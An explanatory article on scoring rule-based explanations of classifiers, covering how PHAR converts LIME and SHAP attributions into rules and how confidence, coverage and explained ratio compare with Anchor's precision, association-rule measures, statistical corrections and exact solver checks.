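# Scoring explanations of AI models by average confidence, coverage and explained ratio

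## Rule explanations and how attributions are turned into rules

Explainable artificial intelligence is the part of machine learning that tries to show why a model gives its outputs. Much of the work deals with classifiers, programs that learn from labeled examples to sort inputs into classes. For instance, a classifier of heartbeat recordings takes in the signal's value at each of several dozen time steps and returns "normal" or "abnormal". In a neural network, the reasons for a prediction are spread across a very large number of learned parameters, so nobody can simply read them off. Researchers therefore write separate programs, called explainers, that probe a trained model from outside and explain a single prediction.

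Different explainers can give conflicting accounts of the same prediction, as Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) note in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations. A common way to choose between explainers is to score every explanation each one produces and compare the averages. Three such averages are confidence (how often the model's prediction matches the explanation's where the explanation applies), coverage (how many inputs the explanation applies to) and explained ratio (how many inputs get an explanation at all). Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa (2025) report all three in *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR*. Their framework, PHAR (Post-hoc Attribution Rules), converts the output of different explainers into one format. A case (many papers write "instance") is one input to the model, such as one heartbeat recording, and a feature is one value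 within it, such as the signal at time step 22.

### What LIME, SHAP and Anchor return

LIME returns a short list of features, each with a weight. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates this with a model that predicts flu, where sneezing and headache carry weight toward the prediction and the absence of fatigue carries weight against it. To get the weights, LIME makes many altered copies of the case by switching parts of it off (dropping words from a text, graying out patches of an image), runs the model on every copy, and fits a linear formula to the results. Copies closer to the original count more. LIME chooses the weights w that minimize the sum of π(z) · (f(z) − w·z′)² over all copies, where f(z) is the model's output for a copy, z′ is a string of ones and zeros recording which parts remain, and π(z) is the copy's closeness to the original. A cap on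 the number of nonzero weights keeps the list readable.

SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), also gives each feature a number, but its numbers must add up to the difference between the model's output for the present case and its average output. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance of "abnormal" on average and 90% for one recording with two features, A and B. The expected output is 60% if only A is known and 50% if only B is known. A then contributes 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes after B, so 30 on average. B contributes 10 or 30, so 20 on average, and the two averages add up to the difference of 50. These averages over all orders are the Shapley values of cooperative game theory. Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a given way of leaving features out, no other additive scheme has all three of these properties: the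 numbers plus the average output equal the model's output, absent features get zero, and a feature's number never falls when its contribution to the model rises. Computing the values exactly is very slow when there are many features, so practical versions of SHAP estimate them.

LIME and SHAP return numbers called attributions, whereas Anchor returns a rule. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) applies it to a model that judges the sentiment of reviews. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", the rule is that the model almost always classifies a sentence containing both "not" and "bad" as positive. Anchor starts from an empty rule, which applies to every sentence, and adds conditions one at a time. For each candidate rule, it generates variants of the sentence that keep the words in the rule and swap others at random for words of the same part of speech, then measures the share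 of variants that get the same verdict as the original. A rule qualifies if that share is, with high probability, at least a chosen level (0.95 in the paper). Anchor returns the most widely applicable of the qualifying rules it finds.

Rules and lists of attributions can't be scored side by side without conversion, because only a rule defines the set of cases it applies to. A rule with the words "not" and "bad" applies to every sentence containing both, so anyone can find those sentences in a dataset and check the model's prediction for each. A positive weight on "not" doesn't define a set of sentences in this way. The weight is right for "not bad" but wrong for "not good", and the list doesn't distinguish between them.

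Experimenters can set the missing boundary themselves. In *Nothing Else Matters*, a forerunner of the Anchor paper, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) applied a LIME explanation to every case within a set distance of the original. In *Anchors*, they simulated a reader who applies LIME's weights to a new case only when the resulting probability passes a threshold. To match Anchor's precision, they needed thresholds from 67% to 91%, depending on the dataset and the model, and they could find the right value only by looking at the test data. A coverage figure obtained this way depends as much on the threshold as on the explanation. Rules also have a limitation: they do not rank their conditions, so they cannot be used in a test that needs the most important feature first.

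### PHAR's conversion, step by step

PHAR converts the attributions into rules, so the explanations from LIME, SHAP and Anchor all take the same form. In an invented example, the model classifies a recording with six time steps as "abnormal", and SHAP gives the six values the attributions 0.02, −0.05, 0.41, 0.07, −0.33 and 0.01.

PHAR first selects features by the size of their attributions. It pools the absolute attributions of all features over all training cases and uses a percentile of the pool as the threshold; Mozolewski and colleagues suggest the 90th as a default. (A variant sets a separate threshold for each feature.) If the threshold is 0.30, time steps 3 and 5 pass. The minus sign at step 5 makes no difference because only the size is compared with the threshold, and once both steps have passed, the gap between 0.41 and 0.33 is ignored too. So a feature that weighed against "abnormal"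 can enter the rule just like one that weighed for it. The rule lists values that have to stay roughly where they are for the prediction to stand, and these can include the value of a feature that weighed against it.

PHAR then perturbs the surviving features by drawing new values at random, each from a range centered on the recorded value, and runs the model on the altered recording. It does this between 1,000 and 10,000 times per case. All the surviving features change at once, because a prediction may stay the same when either of two features changes alone but flip when both change. The range extends to either side by a standard deviation times an adjustable constant. Sources differ on which standard deviation to use. The 2025 paper refers to that of the training explanations, while Mozolewski's 2026 slides, *Beyond Heatmaps*, use that of the features themselves. The version in the slides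 at least has the right units, since the range is made up of signal values.

From the samples PHAR reads off, for each feature, an interval within which the predicted class holds. Say the recorded values are 1.2 at step 3 and −0.4 at step 5, and PHAR samples 0.8 to either side of each. Say also that the model keeps returning "abnormal" as long as step 3 stays above 0.7 and step 5 does not rise above 0.1. PHAR joins the two intervals with "and":

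> If the value at step 3 is between 0.7 and 2.0, and the value at step 5 is between −1.2 and 0.1, then the model predicts "abnormal".

In the paper's notation, a rule is the conjunction of conditions x_f ∈ (l_f, u_f] over all surviving features f, where l_f and u_f are the lower and upper bounds.

Two of the four bounds in the invented rule, 2.0 and −1.2, are only where the sampling stopped. The model might well still predict "abnormal" for a value of 2.5 at step 3, but PHAR did not test that value. The rule may also fail inside its bounds, because separate bounds for each feature form a box, and the region where a neural network predicts one class may have a different shape. The sampling also keeps steps 1, 2, 4 and 6 at their recorded values, whereas another recording that meets both conditions will usually differ at those steps too. Anchor searches for rules that reach a minimum level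 of agreement with the model, whereas PHAR derives the rule first and then measures how often the model agrees with it on other cases. By default, PHAR also repeats the conversion with many settings of the percentile and the sampling range and keeps the settings whose rules score best.

Real rules can be much longer. For one recording in ECG200, a public set of heartbeat recordings with two classes, Mozolewski and colleagues print the rules from all three explainers. Anchor's rule has two conditions, an upper limit at time step 42 and another at step 51. The rule from SHAP has fourteen, at steps 4 to 6, 10 and 11, and 22 to 30. Most of the conditions from LIME fall between steps 36 and 56, and the SHAP and LIME rules share only step 22. Yet all three rules explain the same prediction by the same model. PHAR can merge such rules into a single rule per case, which Mozolewski and colleagues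 call fusion, but someone still has to decide what makes one rule better than another.

### Faithful, plausible or useful

An explanation can be good in three different ways. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model does. Agreement with human expectations, which many papers call plausibility, is how sensible it looks to a person. Usefulness is how much it helps a person with tasks such as predicting the model's next output or catching its errors.

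Dembinsky and colleagues stress that faithfulness and plausibility do not necessarily go together, and the first LIME paper contains an example. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that separates newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's list for one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. However, "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class. A list with "church" and "prayer" on it would have been more plausible but less faithful to the model. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a reader who sees only a strange explanation cannot tell whether the explainer has failed or the model is bad, and in this case finding out required a count of the training data.

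Lundberg and Lee count it among SHAP's merits that it matched human intuition more closely than other methods in user studies. Such a match is fair evidence that an explainer is accurate when the model is simple and people already understand it, but much weaker evidence when the model is opaque, because an explainer that smoothed over the model's quirks would also match intuition well.

A faithful explanation need not be useful. A rule that lists the exact value of every feature of a case always qualifies as an anchor, but it doesn't help with any other case. Ribeiro and colleagues made usefulness central to the Anchor paper through what they call human precision, the share of people's confident predictions of the model's output that are correct. Confidence and coverage are computed from a model, a rule and a dataset, without human participants, so any link between these scores and usefulness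 needs separate evidence.

The scores measure how faithfully a rule describes the model, so Mozolewski and colleagues derive and score rules using the model's predictions as ground truth, not the true labels. Suppose 40 recordings match the invented rule above, the model calls 38 of them abnormal, and cardiologists call only 25 of them abnormal. The rule's confidence is 38 out of 40, and it accurately describes a model that is wrong about at least 13 of those recordings. An auditor wants rules that describe the model's behaviour, including its faults. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues found an anchor for a model of reoffending that included being male and being black among its conditions for predicting re-arrest, and they concluded that the model would be unfair in bail decisions.

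Other scores with similar names use the true labels. Bobek and Mozolewski (2026), two of PHAR's three developers, measure "predictive fidelity" in *Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations* by comparing the rules' predictions with those labels, so a rule scores lower when it reproduces the model's mistakes.

### Where the scores come from

Confidence is older than explainable AI. In *Mining Association Rules between Sets of Items in Large Databases*, Agrawal, Imielinski and Swami (1993) introduced the task now known as association-rule mining and tested their algorithm on sales data from a large retailer. The task is to find rules in records of purchases, and their first example is that customers who buy bread and butter also buy milk. Suppose that 100 of a supermarket's 1,000 purchases include bread and butter, and 90 of those 100 also include milk.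 The rule's confidence is 90%. Its support is 9%, because 90 of the 1,000 purchases satisfy both sides of the rule. Agrawal and colleagues used confidence to measure a rule's strength and support to filter out rules too rare to be statistically sound or useful to a shop.

PHAR's coverage is similar to support but ignores the "then" part of the rule. In the supermarket it would be 10%, the share of purchases that include bread and butter, whatever else is in the basket. *A Comparison of Commonly Used Interest Measures for Association Rules* lists this quantity as coverage, or antecedent support. Multiplying coverage by confidence gives the support. Of 1,000 purchases, 10%, or 100, include bread and butter, and 90% of those, or 90, match the whole rule. Mozolewski and colleagues penalize rules that match fewer than 1% of cases, a cutoff they attribute to the minimum-support filters used in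 rule mining.

In the Anchor line of work, Ribeiro and colleagues' *Nothing Else Matters* initially described coverage as how often people think they can predict the model, and precision as how accurate they are when they do. The same paper also redefined precision so that a computer could estimate it, as the share of altered cases satisfying the rule for which the model's output stays the same. *Anchors* did the same for coverage, defining it as the probability that an altered case satisfies the rule. PHAR's confidence is the same idea as this precision, but PHAR counts over cases in a test set, while Anchor's definitions refer to artificial variants of the case it explains. The same rule can therefore have different coverage under the two methods' definitions.

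PHAR averages confidence and coverage over cases and adds the explained ratio, because a conversion can end without a rule. In PHAR's usage the three scores are:

- **Confidence:** the share of matching cases (those that satisfy all of a rule's conditions) to which the model gives the class named in the rule.
- **Coverage:** the share of all cases that match the rule.
- **Explained ratio:** the share of cases for which the explainer returns an explanation.

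"Coverage" can also mean the share of the features relevant to a prediction that an explanation names. The term "feature coverage" distinguishes this from the coverage of cases.

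## Confidence, the share of matching cases on which the model agrees

PHAR computes a rule's confidence on the test set, the cases held back from training:

> CONF(R) = |T(R)| / |S(R)|

Here S(R) is the set of test cases that match rule R, T(R) is the subset that the model assigns to the rule's class, and the bars stand for the number of cases in a set. If no cases match, the formula divides zero by zero and the rule has no confidence value. Mozolewski and colleagues note that at least the explained case should satisfy its own rule. That case always counts as an agreement, because the rule's class is the model's prediction for it. This can raise confidence a lot when only two or three cases match, but hardly at all when 40 do.

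The way PHAR's settings were chosen may also raise its confidence. Mozolewski and colleagues write that they choose the settings whose rules score best on the test set, and they describe only one split of the data, with 75% for training and 25% for testing. If they used the same cases to choose the settings and to report the scores, the chosen settings scored well partly by luck, and scores would probably be lower on new recordings.

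### Anchor's version

For a rule A that explains a case x, Ribeiro and colleagues define precision, Anchor's counterpart to confidence, as

> prec(A) = E[1 if f(z) = f(x), otherwise 0], with z drawn from D(z|A)

where f is the model's prediction, D(z|A) is the distribution of altered cases that still satisfy the rule, and E is the expected value, which here is simply the share of those altered cases that keep the original prediction.

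Anchor estimates this share, called the rule's precision, from a sample of altered cases. A rule qualifies if P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ, where τ is the required precision and δ limits the chance that Anchor accepts a rule whose precision is below τ. The probability reflects the randomness of the sample, since the rule's precision is a fixed number. If τ lies between the lower and upper limits of the estimate, Anchor draws more cases until the lower limit rises above τ or the upper limit falls below it.

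The guarantee takes a lot of computing. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MAnchors*, report that sampling takes up most of Anchor's running time and that one explanation can take several hours in some settings. They store unfinished rules from earlier explanations and adapt them to new cases, which cut the number of samples by 87% when they explained outputs of the language model Llama 3 8B. PHAR's confidence takes much less computing, since the model runs only once on each test case and the rest is counting, but it has no guarantee.

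### Why one rule can have two values

Suppose a model classifies a recording as abnormal whenever the value at time step 3 is above 0.7 and the value at step 4 is above 0. A rule explaining the model includes only the step 3 condition. Heartbeat signals change gradually, so all 20 test recordings that are above 0.7 at step 3 are also above 0 at step 4. The model classifies all 20 as abnormal, so the rule's confidence in PHAR's sense is 100%.

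For tabular data, Anchor keeps the features in the rule fixed and copies all the others from a single other row of a validation set. In this example, it would combine a high value at step 3 with the rest of another recording. If only 60% of the validation recordings are above 0 at step 4, the rule's precision is about 60%, and Anchor rejects it. Many of the altered recordings would contain a sudden jump between steps 3 and 4 that is rare in real heartbeats.

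Both figures are correct. The 100% is more useful for predicting the model's output for future heartbeats, because those heartbeats will look like the test recordings. The 60% is more useful for learning which values the model relies on, because it shows that step 3 isn't enough by itself.

A rule can also have higher confidence on Anchor's altered cases, which Yu and colleagues describe as lying near the explained case, than on test cases. It can hold for every case in that neighborhood and fail for a test case that meets the same conditions but is quite different at the other time steps. Neither figure proves that a rule always holds, because that would require exact checks over all possible inputs.

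### The probability a model gives its own prediction

Many classifiers return a probability with each prediction, and many papers call that probability confidence. PHAR's confidence doesn't depend on it. If the model gives "abnormal" a probability of only 51% for each of ten matching recordings, the rule still has a confidence of 100%. A model can also give its prediction for one recording a probability of 99% while the rule that explains it has a confidence of 60%, because some other recordings that meet the rule's conditions get the opposite prediction.

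"Confidence" is ambiguous even when it refers to the model's own probability. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) examines two systems, Laya and Jev, that choose between options supplied by the user and return a probability for each. If two options have probabilities of 75% and 25%, Jev's confidence is 0.50, because Jev rescales the top probability so that an even split counts as zero. Laya returns 0.75 as "answer confidence" and 0.19 as "confidence", a figure that measures how evenly the probability is spread over the options.

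A model's probabilities are calibrated if its predictions are right as often as the probabilities imply, for example 90% of the time when the probability is 90%. Calibration compares the model with the true answers, while a rule's confidence compares the model with the rule. Brom and Weigang measured whether decisions with higher probabilities also had more faithful explanations. They found at most a weak relationship, with rank correlations no larger than 0.38 in size, where 1 is a perfect match. A high probability is therefore a poor substitute for checking the rule, even though the same probabilities were good at separating right answers from wrong ones.

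PHAR penalizes rules with a confidence below 0.5. Mozolewski and colleagues justify this limit by citing the default cutoff at which many classifiers turn a probability into a yes-or-no prediction. But that cutoff applies to the model's probability for a single case, whereas a rule's confidence is the share of matching cases on which the model agrees, so the cutoff doesn't justify requiring agreement on at least half of them.

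### Average confidence as "global sufficiency"

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) gives a more formal account of what confidence measures. It divides faithfulness into two properties, sufficiency and consistency. In one example, a model labels landscape photos by habitat, and an explainer justifies the label "savannah" with "contains a zebra". The explanation is sufficient if the model also labels other photos with a zebra as savannah, including photos for which the explainer gives another reason, such as a baobab tree. The explainer is consistent if the model gives the same label to all photos that receive the zebra explanation.

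The local sufficiency of the explanation for a case x is the probability that f(x′) = f(x), where x′ is a random case to which the explanation applies. Global sufficiency is the average of this probability over all cases x, weighted by how often they occur. An anchor applies to exactly the cases within its bounds, so its local sufficiency is the probability that a random case within the bounds gets the same prediction as x, which is the definition of the anchor's precision. The global sufficiency of anchors therefore equals their average precision.

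Dasgupta and colleagues draw x′ from the cases that arise in practice, whereas Anchor draws altered copies of x. Their result therefore fits PHAR's confidence better than it fits the number Anchor computes. If every test case has a rule, PHAR's average confidence over the test set estimates the rules' global sufficiency. The estimate is a little too high because PHAR always counts the explained case among its own matches, whereas the definition draws x and x′ independently.

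Converting attributions to rules also makes sufficiency measurable for LIME and SHAP. Dasgupta and colleagues studied only the consistency of these two explainers, since it is often unclear which other cases a list of attributions applies to. They proved that SHAP is perfectly consistent. Its attributions and a constant add up to the model's output, so two cases with the same attributions must get the same prediction. LIME lacks this property. Perfect consistency doesn't guarantee high confidence, because two recordings can both satisfy a rule that PHAR made from SHAP's attributions for one of them and still have different attributions and predictions.

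Average confidence therefore doesn't measure consistency, and Dasgupta and colleagues find no immediate relation between the two. Suppose an explainer gives the same rule to 10 recordings, all of which the model calls abnormal. Another 30 recordings match the rule but have other explanations, and the model calls 15 of those abnormal. The rule's consistency is 100%, but its confidence is 25 out of 40, or 62.5%. PHAR fits each rule's bounds to one recording, so few recordings would share exactly the same rule and consistency would be of little use.

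High average confidence also doesn't show that the model uses the features in the rules. Suppose the model recognizes savannahs by their dry grass, and every test photo with a zebra also shows dry grass. The zebra rule then has a confidence of 100% even though the zebra doesn't affect the model's answer. Replacing the grass while keeping the zebra would reveal this, which is a reason to use altered cases, as Anchor does, even though they are artificial.

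Sufficiency also depends on the data. Dasgupta and colleagues note that an explanation of an animal recognizer can reasonably ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia, so users may have to measure faithfulness again in each new setting. They set aside whether people can understand an explanation. They also show that nobody can verify the faithfulness of an unknown explainer from samples unless it achieves a kind of compression, meaning roughly that many cases share an explanation. In practice, this problem affects rules that match almost no cases.

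### Three rules for one heartbeat

Mozolewski and colleagues also report the scores of the three ECG200 rules, which explain recording 21, a heartbeat that the model puts in class 0. The two upper limits in Anchor's rule are 0.58 and 0.23 standard deviations above the mean. The rule has a confidence of 0.90 and a coverage, the share of test cases that match it, of 0.20. The rules made from LIME and SHAP each have a confidence of 1.00 and a coverage of 0.02. Anchor's rule is the worst of the three when judged by confidence alone.

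The counts behind these figures suggest otherwise. Mozolewski and colleagues do not report the number of test cases, but they held back a random quarter of ECG200's 200 recordings, which is 50. Their other results fit this number, since the model's accuracy of 86% is 43 out of 50 and a coverage of 0.02 is 1 out of 50. So Anchor's rule matches 10 recordings, and the model puts 9 of them in class 0. The LIME and SHAP rules each match one recording, which must be recording 21 itself.

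| | Anchor's rule | LIME rule | SHAP rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | 2 | 36 | 14 |
| Matching cases | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Matching cases in class 0 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Confidence | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Confidence without recording 21 | 0.89 | no value | no value |
| Confidence with Laplace correction | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Wilson 95% interval | 0.60 to 0.98 | 0.21 to 1.00 | 0.21 to 1.00 |

The simplest correction is to leave out the explained case. The model then agrees with Anchor's rule on 8 of 9 recordings, a confidence of 0.89. The other two rules have no recordings left, so their perfect scores are evidence only about the heartbeat they were built to explain. Those rules may still be right. For example, the model may well put every recording that meets the SHAP rule's 14 conditions in class 0, but this test set has no other matching recordings to check.

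These scores have consequences inside PHAR. One of its methods for combining explainers, called "best", keeps the rule with the highest confidence and breaks ties by a fixed order of explainers. For recording 21 it discards Anchor's two conditions and returns LIME's 36, on the strength of one recording's agreement with itself. (PHAR's combined score, which also takes coverage into account, favors Anchor's rule.)

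Mozolewski and colleagues also check rules by plotting a test recording of the other class and showing where it breaks the rule's conditions. For the SHAP rule they use recording 3, which leaves the required range several times between about steps 20 and 27. But all 49 other test recordings break this rule somewhere, including those in the same class as recording 21. The plot therefore helps readers see what the rule requires, but it can't show that the rule separates the two classes.

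### Corrections for small counts

The Laplace correction replaces s/n, where s is the number of agreements among n matching cases, with (s + 1)/(n + 2). This is the same as adding two imaginary cases, one on which the model agrees with the rule and one on which it doesn't. Anchor's rule, with 9 agreements in 10 matching cases, gets 10/12, or 0.83, and the others get 2/3, or 0.67, so the order reverses. A rule with perfect agreement would need at least five matching cases to score higher than Anchor's. With no matching cases, the formula gives 1/2.

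A corrected score is still a single number, and an interval shows the uncertainty more directly. The textbook 95% interval for a share p is p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n), but it fails here: for one agreement out of one, it runs from 1.00 to 1.00, as if the result were certain. Wilson's interval handles small counts much better. With z = 1.96, its ends are

> [p + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

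For Anchor's rule this gives 0.60 to 0.98, and for the other two 0.21 to 1.00. The intervals overlap too much to establish which rule the model follows most reliably. They are also somewhat too high for all three rules, because they treat the matching cases as a random sample and the explained case is not random.

When all matching cases agree, the lower end of the interval simplifies to n/(n + z²). It takes 73 matching cases to reach 0.95, the level Ribeiro and colleagues required of anchors. ECG200's test set has 50 cases, so no rule could reach that level there. Anchor avoids this limit because it can generate as many altered recordings as necessary.

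A confidence of 0.90 on the test set also doesn't show that the confidence of Anchor's rule over all matching heartbeats is below 0.95. If the model agreed with the rule on 95% of all matching heartbeats, there would still be a 37% chance that it disagreed on at least one of the nine recordings other than recording 21.

Alkhatib, Boström and Johansson (2022), in *Assessing Explanation Quality by Venn Prediction*, likewise give each rule an interval instead of a single value. Venn prediction returns a range of probabilities for a class, and the range is wide when there is little evidence. They found that rules from association-rule mining had narrower intervals than Anchor's rules. These intervals were also closer to 0 or 1, so the rules pointed more clearly to one class.

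Brom and Weigang tested systems that let a model decide alone whenever its probability is above some threshold, with a guaranteed accuracy for those decisions. When they chose the threshold using a point estimate (the accuracy observed in a sample), the decisions fell short of the guaranteed accuracy in 147 of 190 evaluations. Learn then Test, a procedure that requires statistical proof of the accuracy, met the guarantee in all 190. On newly collected data, methods with such safeguards still failed in two of six cases. The setting is different from rule explanations, but choosing the rule with the highest observed confidence is a similar mistake, because that rule often scored highest by luck.

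### When one class is common

A rule can also have high confidence because its class is common. If a model calls 90% of recordings "normal", a rule for "normal" with randomly chosen conditions will have a confidence of about 90%. Association-rule mining usually corrects for this with lift, the rule's confidence divided by the share of all cases in the class. A lift of 1 means that the class is as common among matching cases as among all cases. In the supermarket example, 90% of purchases with bread and butter also include milk. If 85% of all purchases include milk, the lift is 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06, so purchases with bread and butter are only slightly more likely than average to include milk.

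The lift of the ECG200 rules is unknown because Mozolewski and colleagues do not report how many of the 50 test recordings the model put in class 0. If the number was 25, Anchor's rule, with a confidence of 0.90, has a lift of 1.8. If it was 45, the lift is 1, and the rule's confidence is no better than chance. The same problem affects PHAR's minimum confidence of 0.5, which they relate to the chance level. Chance is 0.5 only for a class that the model predicts half the time. In Plane, a PHAR dataset with six classes, it would be about 0.17 if the model predicted all six equally often.

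Lift does not correct for small counts. With 25 recordings in class 0, the LIME and SHAP rules have a lift of 2.0, again higher than Anchor's.

An odds ratio with an interval can deal with both problems. Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues (2017), in *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations*, used one to examine models that predict from an emergency patient's medications whether the hospital will admit the patient. Their explanation of a prediction is a small set of medications whose removal from the record would change it. They put patients with the same explanation in one group, then divided the odds of admission in the group by the odds among the remaining patients. The 95% interval is

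> exp(log(odds ratio) ± 1.96 · √(1/P₁ + 1/N₁ + 1/P₂ + 1/N₂))

where P₁ and N₁ are the numbers of admitted and not admitted patients in the group, and P₂ and N₂ are the same numbers for everyone else.

In one of Krause and colleagues' lists, the hospital admitted 624 of 2,201 patients. Among the 185 whose explanation was the antibiotic vancomycin, it admitted 136. The odds of admission are 136 to 49 in this group and 488 to 1,528 among the rest, which gives an odds ratio of 8.7, with an interval from 6.2 to 12.2. Of the 313 patients whose explanation was sodium chloride, 68% were not admitted, compared with 72% of all patients. The odds ratio for this group is 1.2, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.56. Krause and colleagues mark a group in red when its interval includes 1, because the group doesn't differ significantly from the rest.

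They counted actual admissions, so their odds ratios describe the patients. To describe the model, as PHAR's confidence does, one would count its predictions instead. The formula also fails if any of the four counts is zero, as happens with the LIME and SHAP rules, which have no disagreements. A common fix is to add 0.5 to each count. With this fix, if the model put 25 of the 50 recordings in class 0, Anchor's rule has an odds ratio of 9.4 (interval 1.5 to 59), and the LIME and SHAP rules each have 3.1 (interval 0.12 to 80). On that assumption, only Anchor's rule differs detectably from chance.

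### Scoring attributions with mined rules

PHAR scores a separate rule for each case. In *A new metric based on association rules to assess feature-attribution explainability techniques*, Troncoso-García, Martínez-Ballesteros and colleagues (2025) introduce RExQUAL, which uses association rules to score attributions for a whole dataset. RExQUAL generates the rules from the features that an explainer ranks highest in a forecasting task. It then computes a global support and a global confidence that describe the rules jointly, and combines these into one score for the explainer. They tested it on deep learning models that forecast time series, comparing SHAP, LIME and a new method called RULEx.

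This avoids some of the trouble with recording 21, since a rule mined from a whole dataset usually has to match many cases before it counts. But the score measures the individual explanations less directly. RExQUAL uses the explainer's ranking only to choose which features go into the rules, and then mines the rules itself, so a good score is partly due to the mining. Features can also form strong rules because they are correlated with what the model uses, as the zebra is with dry grass. High global confidence is therefore better evidence that an explainer picked informative features than that it picked the ones the model relies on.

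## Exact checks of whether a rule always holds

An exact check can prove that a model always follows a rule, which test cases can't do, however many agree with the rule. The check treats the model as a mathematical formula and searches for a counterexample, an input that meets all of the rule's conditions but gets a different class. The search covers every possible combination of feature values, including those that no dataset contains. If no counterexample exists, the rule always holds. This result has no sampling error, and the check doesn't need matching cases in a test set. In principle, it could show whether even the 14-condition SHAP rule for recording 21 always holds, although that rule matches no other test recording.

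### A tree with 32 possible inputs

A person can do the whole search by hand for a very small model. The tree below has the same structure as an example in *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022), but with invented feature names. It classifies heartbeats from three measurements, A, B and C. A and B each have four levels (very low, low, medium and high) and C has two (low and high), so there are 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 possible inputs.

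- If A and B are both very low, the tree returns "normal".
- If only one of them is very low, it returns "abnormal".
- If neither is very low, it returns "abnormal" when C is high and "normal" when C is low.

The tree classifies a heartbeat with all three measurements high as abnormal. The rule "if A is high and C is high, then abnormal" always holds, because it matches four inputs, one for each level of B, and the tree classifies all four as abnormal. The rule needs both conditions, because the tree returns "abnormal" for only 5 of the 8 inputs where A is high and 15 of the 16 where C is high.

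"A is high and C is high" is therefore an abductive explanation, a set of feature values from the case that guarantees the prediction and contains no smaller set that also guarantees it. Formally, for a case v with prediction c, a set of features X guarantees the prediction if

> for every possible input x: if x_i = v_i for all i in X, then f(x) = c

and X is an abductive explanation if no proper subset of X does the same. A prediction can have several. "B is high and C is high" is another one for this heartbeat. The definition fixes each feature at an exact value, but the same search works for ranges like those in PHAR's rules.

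Guaranteed explanations can be long, so Izza and colleagues also study a relaxed version. A probabilistic abductive explanation requires that at least a share δ of the matching inputs get the same prediction, and that no smaller subset of its features reaches δ. With δ = 0.93, "C is high" is enough, because 15/16 (0.9375) of the inputs that match it get the same prediction. This share resembles a rule's confidence, but it is calculated over all possible inputs, each counted once, whereas PHAR uses test cases.

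The relaxed version is harder to search for. Extra conditions can't break a rule that always holds, so a program can start with all the features and drop each one that can be removed without breaking the rule. But extra conditions can lower the share of inputs that get the same classification. The tree classifies 21 of the 32 inputs as abnormal, or 66%. That share falls to 63% among inputs with A high, and to 50% among those with A and B both high. A program that drops one feature at a time can therefore stop before it reaches a minimal set. Izza and colleagues found that this rarely happened in tests on real decision trees, where at least 96% of the results were minimal in every setting.

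### Using a solver for larger models

Most models have far too many possible inputs to check one by one. Researchers instead use a solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) describes how to test anchors this way. The solver searches for an input that meets the rule's conditions but that the model puts in a different class from the one the rule predicts. Any such input is a counterexample, and if the solver proves that none exists, the rule always holds. This test requires access to the model's internals, whereas Anchor needs only its outputs.

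*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) applies the test to boosted trees, which add up scores from many small decision trees and choose the class with the highest total. Its toy example sorts animals into seven classes using seven trees, each of which checks one feature. The model classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchor's explanation is that the animal has no hair, milk, teeth or fins. A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian.

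Their program repaired the rule so that it requires a backbone and a tail, and no feathers, milk, fins or legs. Under these conditions the reptile score is at least −0.0445 and every other score is at most −0.0537, so the model always answers "reptile".

For the main experiment, they trained boosted trees with 50 trees per class on five datasets, three of them from the original Anchor experiments. They then explained every distinct case with both Anchor and LIME. LIME requires the user to set the number of features it returns, so they used the size of a known minimal explanation and treated the chosen features as a rule. They called an explanation "optimistic" if the solver found a counterexample.

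| Dataset | Cases | Anchor: optimistic | LIME: optimistic | Average conditions, Anchor | Average conditions after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 5,579 | 80.5% | 61.3% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending (bad loans) | 4,414 | 3.0% | 24.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 3,696 | 99.4% | 94.1% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Compas (reoffending) | 778 | 84.4% | 71.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German (credit risk) | 1,000 | 99.7% | 85.3% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

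Some of the other explanations always held but had unnecessary conditions. This was rare for Anchor (at most 1.7% of explanations) and more common for LIME (up to 20.6%). Lending is the exception in the table, probably because its model relies on very few features, so one or two conditions are usually enough to guarantee its prediction.

The percentages measure how many explanations have at least one counterexample, not how often a typical explanation fails. On the German data, Anchor's rules leave about 19 of 21 features free on average, and one bad combination of their values makes a rule optimistic. Anchor only requires a rule to hold with high probability, so a rule that holds for 96% of altered cases meets its standard but fails the solver's check, which allows no exceptions.

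Marques-Silva defends the stricter standard by pointing out that the Anchor paper describes an anchor as a rule under which changes to the other features "do not matter". That wording can lead readers to treat anchors as guarantees, and the 2019 results show that they shouldn't. But the paper formally defines anchors only in terms of probability, so the results don't show that Anchor's rules fail to meet that definition.

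### How often the rules fail

Model counting is a more practical check because it measures how often a rule fails. It counts how many of the matching inputs get the rule's class, rather than stopping at the first counterexample. The pit viper rule leaves open five yes-or-no features that the model uses: tail, feathers, six legs, backbone and venom. The model classifies only three of their 32 combinations as reptiles, so the rule's precision over all possible inputs is 9%. For real datasets, Marques-Silva cites an earlier model-counting study that found that inputs matching such explanations had a significant likelihood of getting a different prediction.

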